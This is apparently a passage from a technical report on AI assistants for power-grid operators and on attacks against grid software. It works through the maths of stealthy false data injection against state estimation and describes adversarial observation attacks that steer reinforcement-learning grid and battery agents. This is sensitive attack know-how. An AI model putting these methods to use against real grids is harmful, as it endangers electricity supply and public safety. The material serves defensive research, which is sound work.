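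NLR has demonstrated parts of this sequence, but the complete loop from alarm to tested recommendation is still a plan. Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024), in *Digital Twin + AI*, list a demonstration in which a twin automatically validated violations found by contingency analysis. The presentation's abstract describes the next stage, in which the twin verifies the AI's answers, as future work. Choi (2025), in *AVEVA PI System + AI*, lists as proofs of concept eGridGPT exchanging information with control-room software and eGridGPT running a study of operational impacts. The same slides list full automation of the twin and the assistant together as the "next step", as do Kroposki's slides from December 2025.

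Kroposki also shows a sample exchange with SEA-IT. After a disturbance, the operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations. SEA-IT reports that many substations have stopped sending measurements and offers to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and offers to rerun the power flow. Next, it reports falling frequency and offers to redispatch generation. Each offer ends with a yes-or-no prompt. Finally, it warns that a first-level energy emergency is possible and brings up the NERC procedure.

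The order of those answers matters because the reported overloads may rest on old or estimated values when many substations are not reporting. An operator who agrees to redispatch before the link is back could be correcting a problem that does not exist. The slides also do not specify what a "yes" does. If it only starts a study or reminds the operator of a procedure, the tool is human-actuated. If it sends new instructions to generators, the tool is human-supervised and so less protected against intruders.

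### What the published tests show

The only test in the 2024 report is a record-keeping task. Engineers keep one model of the grid for live operation and another for planning, and the same transformer often has a different name in each. Staff at regional organisations usually take several weeks to match the names. Mistral 7B, a small language model, finished the task within a minute when Choi and colleagues instructed it to look for similar names and then check that the area matched.

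To test the result, they used the matches to update the planning model with live switch positions and measurements, then simulated a grid event on it. Power flow on one major path and frequency at one 500-kilovolt bus were very close to the values from the EMS model. This is encouraging but a weak test of the matching. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so it would look right even if some names were matched incorrectly. One wrong match could corrupt the topology by putting a switch position on the wrong line, and the report gives no count of wrong matches.

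Choi and colleagues also describe benchmarking eGridGPT on the exams that NERC sets for human operators, but they publish no scores.

A sample answer in Choi's 2025 slides shows how one wrong word can change the meaning of advice. The operator asks how much more power a transmission path can carry. The path is rated at 3,675 megawatts and is carrying 2,453, so it has 1,222 to spare. The assistant answers that the path "can increase to 1,224 MW from 2,453 MW". The figure is about right (rounding or a slightly later reading could explain the difference of two), but "to" should be "by". Taken literally, the answer describes halving the flow, which contradicts "increase". An experienced operator would notice the contradiction at once, but a program acting on the answer might not.

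### Genesis Mission funding and other pilots

The Genesis Mission is the Department of Energy's programme to speed up research with AI. Its goals for the grid, set out in *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy*, are to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10 per cent. The department selected 278 projects in July 2026 (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*), and further selections in October brought the first-year total to 297 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Selection only opens negotiations, and the department can still withdraw.

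Few of these projects are clearly about advising operators. The closest is at Oklahoma State University, where a team wants to use data that utilities already collect to make faster, risk-aware decisions, especially during storms, with a person always in control. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads a project on decisions in power-system planning and operation, according to PNNL (2026). NLR won a role in 12 of the July projects, but the four it leads concern vibration, semiconductors, the water cycle and fuel-cell catalysts, according to NLR (2026).

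Brookhaven Lab received a larger grid award and will lead a three-year, $14.2 million project with NLR among its partners. The team is building a foundation model, a large model trained on broad grid data that others can adapt, and wants it to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. By comparison, Kroposki's use case for eGridGPT is 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, or roughly one every two seconds. The Brookhaven project is mainly for planning for new loads such as factories and data centres, but a model that fast could also let an assistant test far more options before an operator has to choose.

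Coad (2026), in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*, reports that an NLR team is working with other laboratories on AI for contingency analysis, including storms that knock out many components at once. The team will draw on eGridGPT. Argonne National Laboratory has a language-model "co-pilot" called GridMind, which is a different system from the Grid Mind voltage controller. Argonne reports that GridMind consistently produced correct results with several underlying AI models and is meant to support operators, not replace them.

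California's grid operator, CAISO, is closer to daily use of an AI assistant, but for the less urgent task of reviewing planned outages. Companies file a request before taking a line or generator out of service for maintenance, and CAISO staff check the details and simulate the effect. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a prototype called Genie that learns from past data and procedures to spot anomalies in these requests. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that CAISO had been piloting it for several months. Planned outages are a sensible place to start because staff have time to check the output before anyone opens a breaker. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, has a prototype closer to SEA-IT. EPRI's *Real Time Operations* describes a language-model tool for querying alarm data, which EPRI planned to apply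 to real data in 2025.

Chubu Electric Power Grid's voltage-control models in Japan are a more mature example of AI advice, but their task is much narrower because they do not interpret alarms or answer questions.

### Whether operators would catch bad advice

NLR's engineers insist that the operator should decide. Choi and colleagues give the legal reason that eGridGPT cannot be held accountable. Operators must also pass NERC's exam and document and justify what they do. The technical reason is that language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, while the grid obeys physical laws whatever the model predicts. Official guidance on AI in control systems also favours human oversight.

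The AI's advice may be least reliable in emergencies, when operators have the least time to check it. Kroposki identifies emergencies as the time when operators most need help, but Choi's 2026 slides list extreme cases missing from the AI's training as an obstacle to adoption. Experience helps, because skilled operators tend to recognise a situation from earlier ones and act on that, but a rare emergency may be unlike anything they have seen either. Choi's 2025 slides also present AI as a way to cope with older staff retiring and to train new engineers faster, but new engineers are probably the least able to spot a bad recommendation.

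Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. In a flight-simulator experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, some students had a computer aid that was usually right and others had none. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to point out than students without it, and some followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them. The experiment is weak evidence about certified grid operators, who have years of practice and colleagues in the room. Few studies seem to have measured how often such operators accept wrong AI advice, and neither the 2024 eGridGPT report nor NLR's slides from 2025 and 2026 give any figures on this.

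A rough calculation shows why the missing number matters. The expected number of wrong actions in a shift is

$$n \times e \times (1-t) \times (1-c)$$

where $n$ is the number of proposals, $e$ the share that are wrong, $t$ the share of wrong proposals that the twin stops, and $c$ the share of the remainder that the operator catches. Suppose an assistant makes 50 proposals a shift and 1 per cent are wrong. If the twin stops 80 per cent of those and the operator catches 60 per cent of the rest, a wrong action gets through about once in 25 shifts. If the twin stops none, because it and the assistant rely on the same false feed, the rate rises to once in five shifts. The operator's 60 per cent would probably fall as well, since the control-room display may use that feed too.

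NLR is well placed to measure $c$. RTAG already includes a training simulator and can simulate lost data links, and the eGridGPT design calls for logs that record whether each action came from the assistant or the operator. A useful experiment would test certified operators in both ordinary shifts and emergencies, with wrong proposals rare enough that the operators don't expect them.

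## False readings that pass a grid's error checks

The residual check in state estimation protects a transmission grid's twin against bad data, but engineers designed it for broken meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proves that someone who knows the grid model can alter several readings together without changing the residuals, so the estimate can be badly wrong without setting off an alarm.

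### The estimate and its error check

The proof uses a simplified description that engineers call the DC model, although the grid still runs on alternating current. The model treats every voltage as equal to its nominal value and ignores losses. The active power on a line is then the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance. All the readings follow one linear equation:

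$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown angles and $e$ the meters' errors. The control centre builds the matrix $H$ from the topology and the line reactances. Multiplying $H$ by any set of angles gives the readings those angles would produce.

There are more readings than unknowns, and they are noisy, so no set of angles fits them all exactly. The software chooses the angles that make the weighted sum of squared misfits as small as possible:

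$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z$$

The matrix $W$ gives each reading a weight of $1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of that meter, so accurate meters count for more. The residuals are $r = z - H\hat{x}$. A common test adds up their squares, measured against each meter's typical error, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$J = \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} > \tau$$

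With ordinary random noise, $J$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so engineers can set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, such as 5 per cent.

Now suppose an attacker adds a list of errors $a$ to the readings, and that $a = Hc$ for some list of angle changes $c$. The estimate moves by exactly $c$:

$$\hat{x}_a = \hat{x} + (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W H c = \hat{x} + c$$

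and the residuals stay as they were:

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The altered readings are the ones the grid would have produced if its angles had been $x + c$. The wrong state therefore fits them as closely as the right state would have fitted the unaltered readings, however large $c$ is.

### Three buses and one loop

Take three buses joined in a triangle by lines that each have a reactance of 1. Bus 1 is the reference, with an angle of 0, and the true angles at buses 2 and 3 are −0.1 and −0.2. The flows are then 0.1 on line 1-2, 0.2 on line 1-3 and 0.1 on line 2-3. In matrix form,

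$$\begin{pmatrix} z_{12} \\ z_{13} \\ z_{23} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_2 \\ \theta_3 \end{pmatrix} + e$$

If an attacker changes only the reading for line 1-3, from 0.2 to 0.5, the error check detects the change. The best fit puts the angles at −0.2 and −0.4, which implies flows of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so every reading differs from its fitted value by 0.1. If each meter's typical error is 0.02, $J$ is 3 × (0.1/0.02)², or 75. With one spare reading, the threshold for 5 per cent false alarms is 3.84, so $J$ is far above it. However, the three residuals are the same size, so they don't show which meter is wrong.

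If the attacker also changes line 2-3 from 0.1 to 0.4, the readings fit angles of −0.1 and −0.5 exactly. The added errors are (0, 0.3, 0.3), which is $Hc$ for $c$ = (0, −0.3). If line 1-3 has a limit of 0.4, the twin shows it at 125 per cent of that limit when it is actually at 50 per cent.

The same errors with the opposite sign can hide a real overload. If the true flows are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and the attacker subtracts 0.3 from the last two readings, the twin shows a grid well within its limits.

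| Case | Readings (1-2, 1-3, 2-3) | Size of each residual | Estimated flow on 1-3 | True flow on 1-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One reading altered | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| False overload | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hidden overload | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the triangle, the test checks whether the angle drop from bus 1 to bus 3 is the same by either route. With equal reactances, this means the flows on 1-2 and 2-3 must add up to the flow on 1-3. The single change breaks that rule (0.1 + 0.1 is not 0.5), and the matched one keeps it (0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5). Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that when the meters read line flows, the DC residual test checks only for agreement around closed loops. It therefore never checks a line that belongs to no loop.

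Real grids also meter the power entering or leaving each bus. With those three extra meters, the attacker in the example would have to alter five of the six readings. The altered readings would also show bus 3 drawing 0.9 instead of 0.3, and an operator might well wonder why demand had tripled.

### From a false estimate to dispatch

Suppose generators at buses 1 and 2 can both supply the load at bus 3. If the lines have equal reactances, two-thirds of the power sent from bus 1 takes the direct line, 1-3, and one-third goes through bus 2. One-third of the power sent from bus 2 also uses line 1-3. Moving 0.3 of output from the first generator to the second therefore reduces the flow on line 1-3 by 0.1.

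In the false-overload case, this brings the displayed flow down from 0.5 to the limit of 0.4, and the twin approves it. The first generator was actually producing only 0.3, so the instruction shuts it down to relieve a line that had plenty of room. This mostly wastes money. A hidden overload is more dangerous because nothing prompts the dispatch software to relieve the line, and it may even send more power over it. A trained agent or recommendation service that works from the estimate would start from the same error.

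A large grid leaves more room for error than this triangle. Chu, Pinceti and colleagues (2021), in *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures*, built a simulated energy management system (EMS) to trace how false readings move through it. In this system, state estimation feeds contingency analysis, which passes a list of dangerous outages to a program that finds the cheapest safe dispatch. They tested it on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses. The simulated attacker left generation and total load unchanged and only made load appear to move between buses, which is harder to notice than a tripled demand.

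An attacker who assumed a simple dispatch program, as most earlier studies had, predicted an overload every time. In the fuller simulation, the real flows never exceeded the line's limit. The dispatch program in that simulation keeps enough spare capacity on each line to survive an N-1 contingency, and the false readings used up only part of it.

An attacker who had modelled the whole chain did better, but still could not overload a line in normal operation. A further outage would have caused five overloads, the worst at 112.2 per cent on the target line, while the operator's screen showed a secure grid. The attack therefore removes the safety margin, but overloads lines only if something else fails. This is reassuring, though Chu and colleagues point out that nobody designed the margin as a defence against attackers. An operator who used AI to run lines closer to their limits would have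 less margin.

### From a false reading to an automatic controller

Some software acts on readings that haven't passed through the estimator. Al Homoud, Barpanda and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing a multi-stage cyber threat and its impact on the power system*, simulated such a case at Texas A&M University on a nine-bus grid with three generators. A utility sends a false value for one generator's output to its balancing authority, the body that keeps supply and demand equal in an area. The authority's automatic generation control uses that value to compute a new set point and sends it to the generator, a sequence that takes minutes.

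The controller first works out how far the area is from its targets, the area control error (ACE):

$$\text{ACE} = 10B\,(f - 60) + (T - T_0)$$

Here $f$ is the frequency in hertz, $B$ is a constant that converts frequency error into megawatts, and $T - T_0$ is the change in the power exchanged with the neighbouring area. The new set point is the generator's reported output minus twice the ACE. Before the attack the ACE was close to zero, so the formula returned the reported output. The generator was producing 126 megawatts, but the false reading was 175, so the controller set the new set point to 175.

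This copying of the error depends on the formula. A controller that started from its own last command would have ordered about 126 again.

After the command, the simulated frequency fell almost to zero, rose above 100 hertz and never settled. This does not predict how a real grid would behave, because the model did not yet include governors, the devices that adjust a turbine's power as frequency changes. After Al Homoud and colleagues added governors and reconfigured the automatic control, a step from 178 to 200 megawatts moved the frequency only to 60.017 hertz. That step was less than half the size of the first, so the two runs cannot be compared fairly. The study also assumes that nobody responds to the alarms that the intrusion sets off earlier. Its useful finding is that the false value never went through a residual test, and a controller turned it into a command with no person in the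 loop.

### What the attacker has to know and reach

Liu, Ning and Reiter tested their result on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Altering four meters was enough to introduce some undetectable error in every grid, including the largest, which has 1,122 meters.

These grids have a meter for the power at each bus and one at each end of every line, so if a bus is connected by a single line, only four readings depend on its angle. Altering those four makes some load appear to move between two neighbouring buses, which is probably not what a serious attacker wants. Introducing a chosen error into a chosen angle required altering about 10 meters in most cases on the 300-bus grid, and never more than 27.

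Those figures also assume that the attacker can choose which meters to control. When the attacker controlled a random 30 per cent of them, a suitable set of errors existed about 60 per cent of the time on the 300-bus grid and 10 per cent of the time on the 118-bus grid.

The attacker has to know $H$, which depends on the grid's current topology and line reactances, and has to alter the readings before the estimator uses them. The 2009 paper accepted that this was difficult but still warned of catastrophic effects. The longer version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), is more cautious. It notes that experienced operators may spot something odd, and concludes that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

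### Whether the result holds on a real grid

False readings calculated from a linear model might not pass the checks on a real grid, because real grids and most of their estimators are nonlinear. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested this in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, using real control-centre software running a virtual network of 27 buses. They calculated the false readings from the crude DC model, with every voltage at its nominal value, and targeted one line that was carrying −14.8 megawatts (the sign gives the direction). The attack required changing seven readings from five substations.

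| Error added to the line's reading (MW) | Software's estimate (MW) | Bad-data alarms | Contingency warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 36.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 86.7 | 0 | 10 |
| 150 | 137.5 | 0 | 27 |
| 200 | No solution | – | – |

The software caught an error in the target reading alone once it passed about 20 to 30 megawatts. Matched errors went undetected up to 150 megawatts, more than half of the line's nominal 260. Nonlinearity limited the attack, since at 200 megawatts the estimator failed to find a solution, which an operator would notice. The effect of the 27 contingency warnings is harder to judge, because they might make an operator suspicious or provoke the unnecessary action that the attacker wanted.

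Later work further weakens the objection. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), errors built on the DC model are more likely to trigger an alarm in a nonlinear estimator, but an attacker who knows the estimated state can avoid this. Xiao and Weng (2026) explain the general reason in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. A residual measures how far the readings are from the nearest set that the laws of power flow allow, so false readings that match or nearly match such a set have a small residual, however they were produced.

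Changes in topology are a better objection, because an attacker's copy of $H$ goes out of date when faults occur or operators switch lines in and out for maintenance. However, Teixeira and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a change elsewhere in the grid does not matter if it does not affect the line-flow readings the attacker alters. Margossian, Sayed and colleagues (2019), in *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation*, likewise find that knowledge of one section can be enough, and illustrate this on a 14-bus grid.

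The attacker also needs to match the operator's model, which may differ from the real grid. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* that even operators can lack an accurate, current model, because equipment changes, third parties own some of it and updates are infrequent. An outsider with perfect maps of the real grid could therefore leave a residual that someone with a stolen copy of the operator's twin would not. Stealing the twin would remove most of the difficulty of knowing $H$.

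The strongest objection is still that the attack requires so much access. Altering seven readings consistently at five substations, and keeping them consistent as the load changes, is much harder than breaking one meter. Teixeira and colleagues remark that anybody with such resources could probably do more damage in some other way.

### Protecting meters and changing the lines

Operators do not have to secure every meter. In the triangle, any two of the flows determine both angles. If the operator secures two of the three meters, the attacker can change only the third, and any change to it leaves a residual. Securing only the meter on line 1-2 would not help, because the attack in the example did not alter that meter.

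*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) proves that protecting a "basic" set of measurements, one just large enough to determine the whole state, is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that an operator can detect these attacks. For the 300-bus grid, that means protecting about 300 of the 1,122 meters. This is still a lot of equipment, so Margossian and colleagues propose a way of choosing meters that protects either the whole grid or only selected parts. Partial protection can also help. In simulations in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), giving the detector information about which sensors were secure raised the probability of detection by up to 30 per cent, with no more false alarms.

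Adding unsecured meters is less effective. On the network that Teixeira and colleagues studied, an attacker could falsify any one of about a third of the readings by altering only three or four readings in total. Metering everything possible increased the number of readings the attacker had to alter, but any reading that was open to attack before remained so.

Phasor measurement units help because they measure angles directly. A trusted unit at bus 3 would read −0.2, contradicting the false estimate of −0.5. It would not protect the angle at bus 2, which the attacker could still falsify by altering the readings on lines 1-2 and 2-3. A phasor unit therefore counts towards the basic set like any other secured meter, and an attacker who can alter its readings too has only one more value to make consistent with the rest.

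Another defence is to change the grid so that the attacker's knowledge of it is out of date. Some lines have devices that change their effective reactance, and an operator can vary the settings unpredictably. Suppose the operator raises the reactance of line 2-3 from 1 to 1.25 and updates the twin, while the attacker still adds (0, 0.3, 0.3). The flows no longer agree around the loop, and the attack adds about 3.9 to $J$. With a threshold of 3.84 and ordinary meter noise, the alarm would sound about half the time. Each new set of readings gives another chance to detect the attack, but a much smaller change in reactance would cause a mismatch that is hard to tell from noise.

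The loop theorem shows that multiplying all three reactances by the same factor is useless, as is altering a line that belongs to no loop, because neither changes the loop rule. The operator has to change the reactances of a loop's lines relative to one another, which also shifts real power between the lines and may raise losses.

*Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita, 2022) proposes randomly choosing which sensors the estimator uses. This can expose an attacker who has altered only the readings that the estimator was using before, but not one who has altered every affected reading consistently, because any selection from a consistent set is also consistent.

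### Research in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work studies attackers who don't have the grid model and try to infer it from past readings. Xiao and Weng report that false readings built this way can pass the residual test on nonlinear test grids with 14 to 200 buses. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* finds that recovering the complete set of undetectable errors on a nonlinear grid is almost impossible from readings alone, because the attacker would also have to work out the grid's loops. The two results are compatible, since an attacker needs only some of the undetectable errors. The second result is a good reason to keep a grid's topology confidential.

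The operator has an advantage over the attacker because it already knows the grid's loops. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* uses them to build a detector that doesn't need precise line data, and reports that it works on grids with 14 to 118 buses. The test may overstate the detector's performance, because the attack, as the paper describes it, adds a multiple of the part of the readings that does not fit the grid model. The residual test measures that same part, so these errors should be easier to catch than errors of the form $Hc$. If the attacker had an exact model, the false readings would be consistent around each loop and the detector would miss them.

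Detecting an exact attack requires information beyond the current readings, such as a secured meter or a record of how the grid usually behaves. Chu and colleagues compare the estimated loads in small groups of neighbouring buses with the closest match in past data. On the synthetic Texas grid, this method caught nearly every attack that would have caused a significant overload. It assumes that the past data are clean, so an attacker who tampered with them could make the detector accept the false pattern.

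*Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) tries to recover the grid's true state from false readings. It trains a neural network with the physics of power flow built in, then gives it readings that fit a plausible but false state in one zone of the grid. In a stricter test, the false readings also match the usual pattern of residuals. Because the readings are consistent with each other, the network can recover the true state only by relying on what it has learned about normal operation. A real emergency may look just as abnormal, and an estimator that adjusted those readings toward normal would hide an overload even when there was no attack.

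## Experiments with false readings on trained energy agents

False readings that pass a grid's error checks do more harm if a trained agent acts on them. To measure the effect, researchers alter the agent's observations but not the simulated grid itself. The agent then chooses an action based on the false readings, and the simulator applies it to the grid's actual state. Several of these experiments use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE.

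### Grid2Op and its competitions

RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition in 2019, and later rounds have run on Grid2Op. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the rules. The simulated grid advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent observes generation, demand, topology and the loading of every line (its flow divided by its thermal limit). A line whose loading stays above 1 for too long disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The game ends when a generator or a load loses its connection to the grid.

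The agent can disconnect or reconnect lines, or rearrange a substation. Each substation has two busbars, the metal conductors to which its lines, generators and loads connect. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar splits the substation into two electrical nodes, which changes the routes power takes. This costs almost nothing, whereas changing the output of power plants means compensating their owners. But there are many possible arrangements. *RL2Grid* reports that a substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 possible actions, and that a single substation on the larger test grids can have more than 65,000 configurations.

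The competition has become harder. It began with a 14-bus grid, moved to 36 substations in 2020, and later that year added an opponent that disconnects lines without warning. Most successful entries combine learning with fixed rules. They do nothing until a line nears its limit, and many simulate their best few actions before choosing one. In 2022 the second- and third-placed entries used no learning.

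Agents now run the small grid well but larger ones badly. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues on the 14-bus grid, an agent that combined the best design choices completed 94 per cent of episodes. When an opponent disconnected lines, a similar agent completed none and survived 8.6 per cent of the steps on average, partly because losing certain lines leaves that grid almost impossible to operate. Even so, neither agent beat a greedy program that does no learning.

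*RL2Grid* scores agents by how long they keep a grid running, with 1 meaning a full month. The best average was 0.99 on the 14-bus grid, but no more than 0.29, or about nine days, on the grids with 36 and 118 substations. The benchmark capped training at 48 hours, so agents trained for longer might score higher. An agent that fails in an attack experiment may therefore have been close to failing even without false readings.

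### Why a chosen change works when random noise does not

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an agent's input, chosen to make the agent act badly. Suppose an agent observes the loadings of 100 lines and can either split a substation or do nothing. It scores splitting at 10.4 and doing nothing at 10.0, so it splits the substation. Suppose also that moving any one reading by 0.01 widens or narrows the gap between the scores by 0.005, depending on the line and the direction of the move.

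An attacker who knows the harmful direction for each line can move each of the 100 readings in its harmful direction. The effects add up to 100 × 0.005, or 0.5, which turns a lead of 0.4 into a deficit of 0.1. The agent now does nothing, although no reading has moved by more than one percentage point.

Random noise of the same size pushes the gap up for some lines and down for others, and most of the effects cancel. The typical total is √100 × 0.005, or 0.05, only an eighth of what it would take to switch the action. In general, if $w_i$ is the effect of reading $i$ on the gap and every reading moves by $\epsilon$, the two totals are

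$$\text{chosen: } \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{random: } \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When $n$ readings influence an agent equally, a deliberately chosen change to them typically has $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of random errors of the same size, because random errors partly cancel out. Agents that observe more of the grid therefore tend to be more vulnerable to deliberate changes. The same cancellation made random impedance errors fairly harmless in the New England tests.

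A neural network's scores change almost linearly with small changes in its inputs. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the slopes $w_i$ (a white-box attack). An attacker who can only query the agent can estimate them from how its output responds to slightly different inputs (a black-box attack). The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every reading once by the full amount allowed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the slopes after each one, and pulls back any reading that has moved beyond the allowed amount.

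An attack that changes the agent's action may do little harm. If both scores in the example are accurate, the agent loses only 0.4 by taking the second-best action. The damage is serious when the attack pushes the agent towards a much worse action, or when many small losses add up.

### Two attacks on agents that rearrange the grid

In an early experiment, reported in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) trained a deep Q-network for the L2RPN task and attacked it through queries alone. The attack cut the agent's average reward by 79 per cent, from 202 to 42, while random noise reduced it to 169. The agent's scores for its top actions were very close together, which made it easy for the attack to switch the agent from one to another.

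The agent was already weak before the attack, which makes the result less alarming. It survived an average of 18 steps without an attack and 5 with one. If these are the simulator's five-minute steps, 18 steps is about an hour and a half. The results also varied widely between runs.

The same paper's voltage-control tests offer a better comparison, because they include a conventional controller that plans with an approximate model of the grid. On a 39-bus grid, Chen and colleagues limited the false changes to 5 per cent. The penalties for two RL agents grew to more than five times their original size, while the conventional controller's grew by about 70 per cent. On a 6-bus grid, an attack aimed at one line made an agent charge a battery at peak demand, and the line stayed overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours.

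Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, took their gradient method from Chen and colleagues and tried it on a stronger agent. This agent ran Grid2Op's 14-bus grid for up to 28 days at a time, over 35 episodes. The paper measures robustness by how much reward and survival the agent keeps under attack, and resilience by how long it takes to recover. It compares three sources of false readings:

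| Source of false readings | What it can change | Reward and survival, compared with normal | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | One new bad reading at a time, lasting 30 minutes on average | Above 90% in most cases, but lower at the highest fault rate | 6 to 34 |
| Gradient attack | Every reading at every step, by up to 10% | Above 90% | 1.7 |
| Attacker trained by RL | Up to three readings, replaced by zero or a huge number, or changes of up to 10% | Below 30% | 53 |

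The gradient attack had little effect here, although it could change readings by twice as much as in the 2021 voltage tests. The agent's design is probably part of the reason. L2RPN agents usually do nothing until a line nears its limit, so an attacker has few decisions to influence. When the attack did change an action, the new one was fairly similar to the original.

The trained attacker's success is harder to interpret. Replacing a reading with zero or a huge number is a large change, and a basic plausibility check would catch many such values. Tjhay and colleagues do not report separately how much damage came from blanked readings and how much from subtler changes. Still, blanking alone is unlikely to explain the attacker's success. At the highest fault rate, the random source kept about six readings wrong at once and set a fifth of its faults to zero, yet it did far less harm than the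 trained attacker, which had learned which readings to alter and when.

Under the trained attacker, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or nearly four days, to recover, measured from its largest departure from normal to its closest return. Under the other sources, it took between one and two days. The trained attacker also cut survival to less than a third.

### Voltage control on a 123-bus network

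In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested white-box attacks on a simulated distribution network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. A deep Q-network agent set the solar inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries once an hour. As in Jiangsu, the agent had to keep voltages within a band while limiting losses. The attacker could alter every voltage reading but not the agent's record of its own earlier settings.

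Over 50 simulated days, the agent allowed 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 under FGSM and 5,437 under PGD. Its average daily reward fell from −7.1 to −23.3 under FGSM and to −20.0 under PGD. PGD thus caused more violations but reduced the reward less, which also counts power losses and equipment use. An operator who tested agents by reward alone would wrongly conclude that FGSM was the greater threat to safety.

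PGD also needed smaller changes, with only 44 per cent of its altered readings reaching the maximum of 0.1, compared with 92 per cent for FGSM. If that maximum is in per-unit terms, like the voltage limits in the study, a bus at a normal 1.0 could appear to be at 0.9 or 1.1, twice as far from nominal as the permitted band allows. Although small for a neural network, a change of that size would be startling on a control-room display, and a simple rule comparing each voltage with the previous one might well catch it.

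### A home battery that works against its owner

CityLearn is a simulator that uses recorded weather and energy consumption to model a group of buildings, with agents managing their batteries. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) used a version based on data from Californian homes. The agent they attacked controlled the battery of a single home. It observed 31 values, including temperature, sunshine, electricity price and the battery's charge, and decided how much to charge or discharge.

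Their first agent chose among 20 charging and discharging levels and cut the home's electricity consumption to 88 per cent of what it would have been without a controller. Ordinary white-box attacks changed about 99 per cent of its actions, but consumption rose only to between 91 and 93 per cent of that baseline. The agent usually moved to a nearby level, so it charged a little more or less than it should have. Counting changed actions can therefore greatly overstate the harm.

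The researchers then trained a second agent to waste as much electricity as possible and used false readings to steer the first agent towards the second's choices. Consumption rose to 3.27 times the level without a controller. But this attack changed the temperature readings by several degrees every hour, which anyone plotting them would notice.

Their new method is a compromise. It treats all charging as one choice and all discharging as another, then alters the readings, within a fixed limit, to push the agent as hard as possible from one choice towards the other. They tested it on a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent, which can choose any charging rate. With changes of up to 5 per cent of each reading's normal range, the method reversed 96 per cent of the agent's decisions. The home's consumption rose to 1.24 times its level without a controller, and its daily peaks rose to 1.93 times theirs.

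Broda-Milian and colleagues also checked whether their attacks were easy to detect, which few studies do. They reduced the changes to 3 per cent and did not alter the clock or solar readings. The false readings then passed a statistical test that compared their overall distribution with that of the true ones, but still raised the SAC agent's consumption by 8.5 percentage points. A second test, on how much readings changed from one hour to the next, distinguished the false readings from the true ones, because the attack falsifies each hour's readings separately. Detecting a single false hour would be much harder, since nearly 98 per cent of those hourly changes were within the normal range.

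An attacker does not need a copy of the agent. In another test, the researchers trained an imitation of the agent on its past observations and actions, then used the imitation to compute the false readings. This attack needed larger changes to cancel the savings, about 6 per cent of the readings' range for the SAC agent and 13 per cent for the agent with 20 levels. Random noise had no significant effect even at 20 per cent.

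One home's battery cannot endanger a grid, but the paper cites earlier simulations on a model of the Polish grid in which well-timed control of less than 5 per cent of total demand could set off cascading failures. CityLearn does not model the wider grid, so the study does not show how many homes an attacker would have to target to cause such failures.

### Training on falsified inputs

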